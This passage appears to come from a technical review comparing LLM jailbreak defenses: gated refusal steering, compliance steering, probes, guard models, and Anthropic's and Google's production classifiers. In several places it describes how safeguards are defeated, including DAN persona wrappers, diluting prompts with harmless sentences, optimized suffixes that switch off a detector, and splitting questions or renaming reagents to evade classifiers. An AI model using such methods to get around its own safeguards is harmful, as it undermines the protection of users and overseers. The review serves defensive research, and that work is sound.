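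Even after that calibration, the gate missed 9% of harmful prompts in Gemma, 15% in Qwen and 32% in Llama. Gemma refused only about 9% of the prompts its gate missed, although the undefended model refused 70% of all harmful prompts. Part of that gap is probably because Gemma was more likely to answer the missed prompts anyway.

Erasing the direction may be an especially risky way to steer toward compliance. Erasure barely changes a harmless prompt whose projection is near zero, but if the probe mistakes an attack for a harmless prompt, erasure removes the attack's whole harm signal, however strong. When Aziz and colleagues erased the direction on every high-resource prompt, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86% to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

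A defender could limit the damage with two thresholds, steering toward compliance only when the probe's score is very low and not steering when it is in the middle range. In the low-resource study, harmful prompts that the defended models answered were closer to the classifier's boundary than those the defense corrected, which supports the idea. But safe questions that sound dangerous are also likely to get middling scores, so using two thresholds would leave many needless refusals in place.

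### Compliance steering without a gate

Several studies apply similar steering to every prompt, so they do not measure the risk of bidirectional steering directly. The loss of safety they find is roughly an upper limit for a gated version with the same vector and strength, because that version would weaken the model only against attacks that its trigger misses.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) reversed a refusal vector made with CAST's recipe to get a compliance vector. They used only harmless instructions, as a developer who wanted a more helpful model might. Steering with this vector cut refusals of 100 harmless Alpaca prompts from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B and from 2% to zero in Llama 3 8B. It also raised Llama 3's attack success rate on HarmBench's 400 text requests from 2% to 38.5%, with no jailbreak.

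The vector also raised the success rate of an existing automated jailbreak, which combines persuasion techniques, from 77% to 95% on Llama 2 7B. If a gate missed 10% of such attacks, bidirectional steering would raise overall attack success from 7.7% to 9.5%. For the direct requests to Llama 3, the same miss rate would raise it from 0.2% to 3.9%. Both estimates assume that the missed prompts are typical and that refusal steering stops all the others.

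Compliance steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to comply. It also moved the hidden states of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues report that 61% of the harmful prompts crossed the boundary in a two-dimensional plot, though such plots distort distances. A vector for JSON-formatted answers had a similar but weaker effect. It raised the attack success rate of direct requests to Llama 2 from zero to 11.5%, so steering can weaken refusal even when it has another target.

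Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found a geometric explanation for such side effects. They steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on 100 harmful requests with and without simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made attacks more successful. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on prefix-injection attacks.

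The team also measured needless refusals for two vectors in the Qwen models. The vector pointing away from refusal reduced them, and the vector pointing toward refusal increased them sharply. On benign prompts, bidirectional steering pushes the model directly away from refusal, so it should be close to the worst case when the probe mistakes an attack for a benign prompt.

Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced the average effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed part.

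### OPIUM

In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) looked for a steering vector that keeps its intended effect without weakening refusal. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) and toward a survival instinct. The corrigibility vector raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen from 28.7% to 45.0%.

OPIUM starts from the original vector, v_A, and adjusts a new vector v of the same length to minimize

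‖z_v(x) − z_{v_A}(x)‖² + λ·‖z_v(y) − z₀(y)‖²

Here z is the hidden state at a later layer, and its subscript is the vector the team added earlier, or 0 for none. The first term makes the new vector act like the original on benign prompts x. The second makes the model behave as if unsteered on harmful prompts y, and λ balances the two terms. The optimization used 32 prompts of each kind and took minutes. It brought attack success back to about the unsteered level while keeping the intended trait.

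One fixed vector can affect harmful and benign prompts differently because later layers are nonlinear. The team used this to make a refusal vector selective without a gate, by matching the steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on benign ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 320 HarmBench requests and how often the model fully complied with 318 safe prompts from FalseReject, another over-refusal test.

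| Model | Vector | Attack success | Safe prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| | Refusal | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| | OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 25.3% | 43.7% |
| | Refusal | 15.3% | 39.0% |
| | OPIUM | 20.3% | 41.0% |

In Qwen, OPIUM improved both measures over the unsteered model, but it lowered attack success by only 5 percentage points, compared with 18 for the plain refusal vector. In Llama, OPIUM achieved half of the plain vector's reduction in attack success, and the model still answered fewer safe prompts than it did without steering.

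A bidirectional defense could apply the same optimization to its compliance vector, so that the model would respond to a missed attack more as it would without steering. This may be harder than keeping a corrigibility vector from weakening refusals, because a compliance vector is meant to suppress them. Aravindan and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are closely entangled.

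## Does the trigger beat steering every prompt, and does steering beat a fixed refusal?

Steering only when a good trigger fires works better than steering every prompt, because it stops about as many attacks and causes far fewer needless refusals. However, steering has not beaten a fixed refusal message. In the most direct comparison, the two performed almost identically on short answers, and steering broke down on longer ones. The best remaining argument for steering is that it may produce more helpful refusals.

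Bosco and Srinivasan compared triggered steering with steering every prompt and with a fixed refusal, changing only how the system used the same detector and steering direction. Comparisons between whole systems, such as FGAS and CAST, change several parts at once. Mitra compared five methods but has withdrawn the results.

### The experiment

The main test model, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is a state-space model. It has no attention and instead carries information from one token to the next by updating a running memory. The team also tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, the recurrent network RWKV-6, and Zamba2 7B, which combines attention with Mamba layers.

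Bosco and Srinivasan call the point just before a layer's output joins the residual stream the write site. This is the output of the memory block in Falcon-Mamba and the output of attention in Llama and Mistral. They compute the refusal direction at the write site as the usual difference in means, using AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, and scale it to length one. In Falcon-Mamba, the defense adds this direction at eight layers with α = 4.

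The detector is a linear probe on write-site activations, averaged over the prompt. It fires if the estimated probability of harm is above 0.5. Its benign training examples are safe XSTest questions that sound dangerous. The training set includes both harmful and benign prompts with and without jailbreak templates.

The team tested each attack with 200 harmful prompts and limited answers to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, to classify whether the answers were harmful, and measured over-refusal on 100 safe XSTest questions.

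### Gated and always-on steering

The table shows attack success on Falcon-Mamba for three kinds of jailbreak, and the share of safe questions that the model refused.

| Defense | Prefix injection | Role-play | Fictional framing | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Always-on steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
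| CAST baseline | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

Always-on and gated steering have identical attack success because the detector fired on every attack. Gated steering and no defense have identical over-refusal because it fired on none of the safe questions. In general, if the trigger fires on a share t of attacks and a share f of benign prompts, then

attack success = t·A_on + (1 − t)·A_off

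over-refusal = (1 − f)·b + f·s

A_on and A_off are the attack success rates with and without steering. The model refuses a share b of benign prompts without steering and a share s of flagged benign prompts with steering. Always-on steering means t and f are both 1. In this test t was 1 and f was 0, so gating got the best value on each line.

The other models followed the same pattern. Always-on steering raised refusals of safe questions from 10% to 87% in Llama and from 11% to 69% in Mistral, while gated steering left both models at their original rates. In Zamba2, always-on steering at the attention output made the model refuse 99% of safe questions, so the low attack success came largely from refusing almost every prompt.

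The false-positive rate of zero is limited evidence of how the detector handles other safe prompts, because its benign training examples and its test prompts were both safe XSTest questions. On OR-Bench's hard subset, which it had not trained on, it flagged 21% of safe prompts. At that rate, gating would still be much better than steering every prompt, but it would steer some safe prompts too.

### Benign prompts inside jailbreak templates

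Bosco and Srinivasan also trained a plain detector without any jailbreak templates. It fired on 78% of benign prompts wrapped in a template in Falcon-Mamba, and on all of them in Llama and Mistral. It was detecting the template, as a signature trigger does. Adding wrapped benign prompts to the training set cut all three rates to zero, and the detector still fired on every wrapped harmful prompt.

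Attack success hardly changed, because both versions of the detector fired on the attacks. A test that reports only attack success and refusals of plain safe questions would therefore not show the difference between the two versions. The fix failed at one site, the output of Zamba2's Mamba layers, where the detector fired on every wrapped benign prompt even after the extra training.

### Why the CAST baseline scored 100%

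Only 9.5% of the answers to harmful prompts in the CAST row were coherent, so attackers did not get useful instructions every time. The rest were mostly repetitive text that was neither a refusal nor a usable answer, but the judge counted it as harmful. Kadali and Papalexakis instead counted garbled replies as blocked.

This baseline also differs from Lee and colleagues' full system. It uses Bosco and Srinivasan's detector and threshold, but unlike their gate, it estimates the refusal direction from the residual stream and steers there. At its best steering strength, α = 2, the attack success rate under prefix injection was 41%.

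When the team held the size of the push constant, where they estimated the direction mattered more than where they added it. On Falcon-Mamba, the direction estimated at the write site left attack success at 6% whether they added it there or in the residual stream. A direction estimated from the residual stream left attack success at 100%, again with broken text. On Mistral, attack success was 15% with the write-site direction added at the write site, 23% with the same direction added in the residual stream, and 48% with the direction estimated from the residual stream.

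Residual-stream directions can still work at lower strengths. In Llama, steering at 5% of the residual stream's usual length lowered attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and the text stayed fully coherent, though the test used only 40 prompts. Arditi and colleagues' directions also came from the residual stream. The CAST result is better read as a warning about strength and direction than as evidence against CAST's trigger.

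### Carrying the direction to another model

Bosco and Srinivasan present the gate mainly as a test of where refusal is readable, and say it adds no defensive strength of its own. They were more interested in whether different architectures represent refusal in the same way. To test this, they ran the same prompts through Llama and Falcon-Mamba, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and used it to carry Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba.

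Removing the transported direction raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 44%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised it to 41.5%, and removing a random direction as a control resulted in 9%. A rotation can't create a direction to fit the target, so this is fairly strong evidence that the two models share a representation.

The result could help a defender who has few labelled prompts for a new model. With 64 labels and a false-positive rate of 5%, a transported direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category missing from the labels, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed from the same labels in the new model. For this test, the team used a more flexible linear map instead of a rotation.

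### Attacks on the trigger

If an attacker keeps the trigger from firing, gated steering leaves the model undefended, a weakness that always-on steering avoids. This can happen even without tuning the attack. On RWKV-6, the detector fired on every plain harmful prompt, but on none of them when the team wrapped them in "Do Anything Now", a well-known persona jailbreak. Steering therefore never turned on, and attack success stayed at 19%. Always-on steering lowered it to 8%.

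Attackers can also dilute the signal by adding harmless sentences after the request, which lower the score because the detector averages over the prompt. Attack success on Falcon-Mamba rose from 2.5% with two such sentences to 90% with eight. The threshold was the problem, since harmful and benign prompts still had very different scores. With the threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate on benign prompts, the detector fired even with 256 added sentences.

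They also replaced the plain average with one that gives more weight to tokens with high harm scores:

s_pool = Σ wₜ·sₜ, where wₜ = exp(τ·sₜ) / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)

Here sₜ is the harm score of token t, and τ sets how strongly the weights favor high scores. Suppose a prompt has one token that scores 8 and nine that score −4. The plain average is −2.8, which looks benign, but with τ = 1 the high-scoring token gets almost all the weight and the pooled score is about 8.

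A more capable attacker can search for a suffix that lowers the detector's score directly. Such a suffix cut the plain average's detection rate on Falcon-Mamba from 100% to zero and raised attack success from 6.7% to 95%. The weighted average detected all of these prompts, and still did after the team ran 200 rounds of search against it. A suffix leaves the request's own hidden states unchanged, so the request keeps its high scores. The test doesn't cover text placed before the request.

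The team also optimized suffixes with the steering on during the search, so that the attack could adapt to it. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the gate lowered attack success from 15% to 1%. The abstract emphasizes this robustness result, but the search targeted the steering, not the detector. The suffix that did target the detector had switched the original gate off completely.

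On Mistral, always-on steering was better than triggered steering at resisting suffixes tuned against the defense. According to ShieldGemma, a Google judge model that the team trusted more for this attack, ordinary optimized suffixes succeeded 3.7% of the time against triggered steering, while the tuned suffixes succeeded 15.3% of the time, close to the 16% to 18% without a defense. Always-on steering held the tuned attack to 2.3%. The tuned suffixes had lowered the detector's scores, so the weakness was in the trigger. But always-on steering also made the model refuse 69% of safe questions, which is too many for most uses.

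### How refusals rise with steering strength

One alternative to a trigger is to steer every prompt gently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured how refusals change as steering gets stronger. Its test set has 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and the team chose many of the benign ones because the model already refused them. The table gives results for a safety direction computed from the WildGuardMix dataset.

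| Model | Strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 44% | 26% |
| | 0.5 | 49% | 29% |
| | 1.0 | 58% | 31% |
| | 2.5 | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 95% | 25% |
| | 30 | 97% | 59% |
| | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The changes within each series are more informative than the absolute refusal rates, which are uncertain. The team chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, but the Llama series starts at 44% and 26%.

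Weak steering was somewhat selective. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased Llama's refusals by 14 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 5 on benign ones. This selectivity disappeared at higher strengths. In Gemma, raising α from 10 to 60 increased refusals by only 5 points on harmful prompts, because the model already refused nearly all of them, but by 74 points on benign prompts.

The other ten refusal directions eventually produced similar results, though at different rates as α increased. At α = 30, Gemma refused 38% to 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction. Bosco and Srinivasan found a similar trade-off in Falcon-Mamba when they steered only the part of the block's output that bypasses the memory. As they increased the steering strength, attack success fell from 100% to 17.5% and refusals of safe questions rose from 13% to 43%.

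A trigger limits how much over-refusal steering can cause. In the over-refusal formula, steering strength affects only s, which can't exceed 1, so over-refusal can't rise above (1 − f)·b + f at any strength. With always-on steering, f is 1 and the limit is 100%.

### Steering and a fixed refusal message

Detect-then-refuse reaches that limit because it refuses every flagged prompt. Steering is better only if the steered model answers many of the benign prompts that the detector flags by mistake. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this on Falcon-Mamba, using the same detector for both policies. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so their rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

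| Policy | Attack success | Safe XSTest questions refused | Safe OR-Bench-hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Gated steering | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

On OR-Bench-hard, the detector's false-positive rate f was 21%, and the undefended model refused a share b of 32.5%. A fixed message refuses every flagged prompt, so s is 100%. Steering produced refusals on 94% of the benign prompts that the detector flagged. The formula then gives

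fixed refusal: 0.79 × 32.5% + 0.21 × 100% ≈ 46.7%

gated steering: 0.79 × 32.5% + 0.21 × 94% ≈ 45.4%

Both estimates are about one point below the measured rates. They assume that the detector's false alarms are independent of the model's own refusals. More overlap between false alarms and refusals would lower the measured rates, so the overlap was probably a little smaller than expected by chance.

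The difference between the two policies is f·(100% − 94%), or about 1.3 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 80 prompts, in which case the measured gap is one prompt. Improving the detector would help far more than improving the response to flagged prompts. If f were 5% instead of 21%, both policies would refuse about 36% of the prompts.

In principle, a builder could choose a weaker steering strength that still makes the model refuse attacks but lets it answer most benign prompts flagged by mistake. Gemma's figures at α = 10 suggest that some models may have a range of strengths where this works, but Falcon-Mamba did not. Steering it blocked the attacks at α = 4, but was too weak at lower values and made the text incoherent at higher ones.

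Measured only by attack success, a fixed refusal should work better than steering against role-play attacks. With steering, 30% of these attacks still succeeded on Falcon-Mamba, and on Mistral steering raised their success rate from 63.5% to 78%. The detector fired on these prompts, so a fixed refusal would have blocked nearly all of them.

### Why role-play survives steering

Steered answers to role-play attacks often began with a refusal and then complied. On Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 without steering, but at least 28 of those 169 went on to give instructions. The role-play persona stays in the context while the model writes, and seems to make the model comply after it has begun to refuse.

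A stronger push toward refusal only made the text worse, so Bosco and Srinivasan computed a second direction, the average change that the persona template makes to the activations of a harmful prompt. In a single-layer version of the defense, adding the refusal direction alone lowered attack success from 81.5% to 38%, removing the persona direction alone lowered it to 79.5%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%.

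This fix did not carry over to RWKV-6 or Zamba2. Applying it to every prompt raised attack success from 19% to 57% in RWKV-6 and from zero to 8.3% in Zamba2. A builder would have to test it separately on every model and probably for every kind of persona.

### Longer answers

The 64-token limit matters a great deal. The team repeated the Falcon-Mamba test with answers of up to 256 tokens, counting an answer as coherent if it passed an automatic check for repetition.

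| Strength α | Prefix injection success | Role-play success | Coherent answers, prefix injection | Coherent answers, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 82.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 91.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 55.0% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No steering strength both blocked attacks and kept the text coherent. At α = 4, the setting used for the earlier results, about nine in ten answers to prefix injection were incoherent. The defense adds the steering vector at every token, and each new token depends on the text so far, so the damage probably accumulates.

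A 64-token test can also miss harmful instructions that come after an opening disclaimer. HarmBench uses 512 tokens. The longer test covers only Falcon-Mamba, so steering may last longer in Llama or Mistral.

A fixed refusal avoids the problem because the detector triggers it before the answer begins and the model writes nothing, which also saves compute. A separate input classifier could trigger the same message, but using one would change the detector as well as the response.

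### Can steering produce better refusals?

Refusal rates don't measure the quality of a refusal. A fixed refusal gives the same message to someone asking how to hot-wire a stranger's car and to a crime writer whose harmless question the detector flagged by mistake. The writer learns nothing about what went wrong or how to ask differently. Changing the model's internals can make refusals more informative, as SafeSwitch showed.

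The choice of steering vector also affects the reason the model gives for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered Gemma along each of its 11 directions on 25 harmful prompts per direction. With the safety direction from WildGuardMix, the model cited safety or ethics in every refusal. With a direction from requests that treat the model as a person, it cited its own limitations in every refusal. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it refused by saying that it was an AI and could not steal, rather than that the request was harmful.

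*ALTSTEER* tries to control directly what a refusal says. It finds that existing steering methods often answer harmful prompts with short stock replies such as "I can't answer that." Its own method starts with a refusal, then moves toward an explanation and a safe alternative. For the hot-wiring request, the model might decline, mention the risk of theft, and suggest calling a locksmith.

The method uses two vectors. The refusal vector is the average hidden state on harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average on harmful prompts that it answers. For the alternative vector, the team uses two system prompts on the same harmful requests. One asks for a short refusal with a reason and a safe alternative, and the other asks for a short refusal and nothing else. The difference between the average hidden states is

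v_alt = μ_explained − μ_simple

The team then removes the part of v_alt along the refusal vector, so the rest should mostly represent the explanation and the alternative.

The strengths change as the model writes. At token i of an answer with a maximum length of T tokens,

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0)·(1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0)·(1 + √(i/T))

With a limit of 400 tokens, for example, the refusal push falls to half its starting strength by token 100 and to zero by token 400. The alternative push grows to 1.5 times its starting strength by token 100 and to double by token 400. A fading refusal push might reduce the damage that constant steering did to Falcon-Mamba's longer answers, but it might also make it easier for a persona to pull the answer back toward compliance.

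The trigger averages the cosine similarity between the last prompt token's hidden state and the refusal vector across all layers, and fires if the average is positive. It therefore detects whether the model is leaning toward refusal rather than whether the request is harmful. In the team's comparison, CAST's trigger fired on many math problems and Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts, while this trigger separated math problems from harmful prompts more consistently.

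That design is better suited to improving refusals the model would probably have given anyway than to catching jailbreaks, because attacks that suppress the refusal signal could also keep this trigger from firing.

*ALTSTEER* reports that its method made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B give more constructive safe answers to harmful requests while preserving their performance on benign tasks. The benefit was greatest in models that otherwise gave short refusals. GPT-4o judged whether each answer refused and whether it offered an alternative. The team also checked whether the alternatives were unsafe, since a longer reply gives the model more room to include something harmful, a risk that a fixed message avoids.

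These results support using steering to produce better refusals, but they don't show that it's the best method. The alternative vector comes from explained refusals, which a one-sentence system prompt elicited. A detector could add that sentence whenever it fires, instead of steering. A jailbreak might override the instruction more easily than it could a steering vector, so a fair test would compare the two methods on jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

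## How do these defenses compare with separate input classifiers?

At the same false-positive rate, a good separate classifier usually detects harmful prompts somewhat better than a simple probe, but a probe adds almost no compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report their best results from using the two together. None of the studies compared here tests gated steering against a separate classifier on attack success. But steering and a fixed refusal performed almost identically with the same detector, so the choice of detector probably matters more than the choice of response.

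### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to judge whether text is harmful. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, checks a prompt against a list of hazards and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score with an adjustable threshold, researchers compare the probabilities of the two verdicts:

s = ln P(unsafe) − ln P(safe)

WildGuard (a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B) and ShieldGemma also classify inputs. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) also describes a newer kind of service, TypeSafe's Jev, which answers a yes-or-no question about the input with a calibrated probability.

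A company that uses a chatbot through an API can put a guard model in front of it, because a guard model needs only the text, and can keep the same guard when the provider updates the chatbot. Only the provider, or someone running an open model, can install a probe, since it needs the chatbot's hidden states.

An update to the chatbot can also break the probe. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted harm directions on four small base models and applied them to the instruction-trained versions. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell by at most about seven percentage points in three of the families, but from 75.1% to 17.5% in Gemma 3. Fitting a direction to the new version restored the lost accuracy and needed only 100 harmful and 100 benign examples, but developers have to remember to do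 this after an update.

The guard model's disadvantage is that it has to process all the text again with its own weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Llorente-Saguer's probes added about 4 milliseconds to each prompt.

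### Detection at the same false-positive rate

Llorente-Saguer compared probes with guard models on 670 harmful prompts and 750 benign ones. A third of the benign prompts were safe XSTest questions. The probes were used on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 93.2% |
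| Probe, last template token (four chat models) | 0.993 | 90.8% |
| Probe, all prompt tokens (12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The best probes came close to Llama Guard 3, even though the models they probed were much smaller. ShieldGemma missed about 70% of the harmful prompts at this threshold despite its high AUROC. But a 1% false positive rate here means only seven or eight benign prompts, so the detection rates are imprecise. All the prompts were plain English requests without jailbreaks.

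The test also exposed a flaw in a common way of training probes. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never do, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark scored an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything. FGAS's trigger was trained on the same two datasets, as were many others.

Mishra and colleagues used harder prompts. They tested 15 chat models on 1,712 harmful requests with slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers, and on 536 harmless ones with jailbreak wrappers or alarming words. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the chat model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts that each method caught. The probes and text classifiers all learned from the same 4,000 examples.

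| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Neural-network probe | 36.0% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 34.9% |
| The chat model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Linear probe | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard | 24.1% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |

The probes all scored an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in their training data, but the best one missed nearly two-thirds of the reworded prompts. Llama Guard 3 also beat the original version of Latent Guard on every model, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found Llama Guard 3 comparable or weaker.

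The third row casts the most doubt on the advantage of probes. A sentence embedding is a vector that a small, separate text model computes for a whole prompt, with no access to the chat model. If a classifier on embeddings does as well as a probe, most of what the probe detects must be available from the text alone. The exception was persuasive prompts, on which the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the matching embedding classifier's, and higher in all 15 models.

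These probes read the last token of the user's instruction. When the team moved the original Latent Guard to the last template token, it caught 43.9%, more than Llama Guard 3. But its score there mostly followed whether the chat model would refuse, as Zhao and colleagues' work would predict, so a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing can also lower the score. The table's refusal rate is probably too low, because the team counted refusals by matching phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

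Even when defenses are compared at the same false-positive rate, the result depends on which benign prompts were used to set that rate. With the threshold set only on harmless prompts containing alarming words, the linear probe caught far more harmful prompts than the chat models refused. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4% of them.

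Like Song and colleagues' comparison of AISA's risk score with guard models, both of these tests measure detection only.

### Comparisons without a shared false-positive rate

Other studies are more favorable to probes, but they compare the detectors at different operating points. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters reached an F1 score of 86.9, against 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets, which they call competitive with guard models over 1,000 times larger. F1 scores don't show which detector would catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms. A probe also has an advantage when its training and test prompts come from the same collection and the guard model's training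 data comes from elsewhere.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports the most lopsided result. Given both the prompt and the model's answer, Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 40 answers to prefilled attacks and none of 40 to AutoDAN attacks, although 70% to 100% of the answers contained harmful content. A probe that read the opening of the answer detected these attacks. But when the team kept the prefilled opening and replaced the harmful request with harmless filler, the probe still fired on nine of ten samples. It was apparently detecting the opening's compliant wording, which can also appear in harmless answers.

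### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system combines a probe with a separate classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the system's predecessor, Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

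That design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers could split a harmful question into pieces, for example across several functions in a codebase, and tell the model to reassemble it. They could also tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that never received the prompt. Such tricks made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

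Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute. They then added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening.

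The probe reads every layer of the protected model and gives each token t a harm score sₜ. During training, the team averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens to get s̄ₜ, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm. As in BarrierSteer's training data, all the tokens share one label, here for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as half harmful. The team therefore weights each token's error by

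uₜ = exp(s̄ₜ) / Σ exp(s̄ⱼ)

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 4. The first two points each get less than 0.1% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a large penalty.

The team compared the probe with two separate classifiers, setting each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then tested the detectors on about 7,000 attempts by human attackers whose earlier work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, which beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged benign scientific questions more often than either classifier did, so detectors with equal refusal rates on one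 set of benign prompts again had different rates on another.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe was less likely to miss the same attacks as the larger classifier.

In the production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, an exchange goes to the fine-tuned Haiku classifier if the probe's score crosses a threshold. The final score is then

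s_final = 0.55·s_probe + 0.45·s_classifier

For example, if a chemistry student's question scores 3 on the probe and −5 on the classifier, the final score is −0.6. With a cutoff of zero, the student would get an answer even though the probe flagged the question.

The team recruited people to attack each version and offered rewards of up to $35,000. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

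| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system faced about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The ranking in the third column is only weakly supported. At the rate measured for two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is little evidence that the probe improved security. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the rewards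 and some target questions over the course of testing.

The reduction in compute is much clearer. The probe system adds about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline account for part of the fall in overhead from 150% to 27.8%, and replacing the first classifier with a probe then reduced it by another factor of eight.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without changing users' answers. The probe alone escalated 5.5% of queries, far too many to refuse outright. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, some of which may have been harmful. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came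 before the exchange classifier and the probe were added. The version without a probe refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

Anthropic also argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. Bosco and Srinivasan's suffix attack on their own detector shows that this is not true of every probe. But users of a hosted model can't read its hidden states, which should make such a suffix harder to find.

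### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained Google DeepMind's probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes check only the input.

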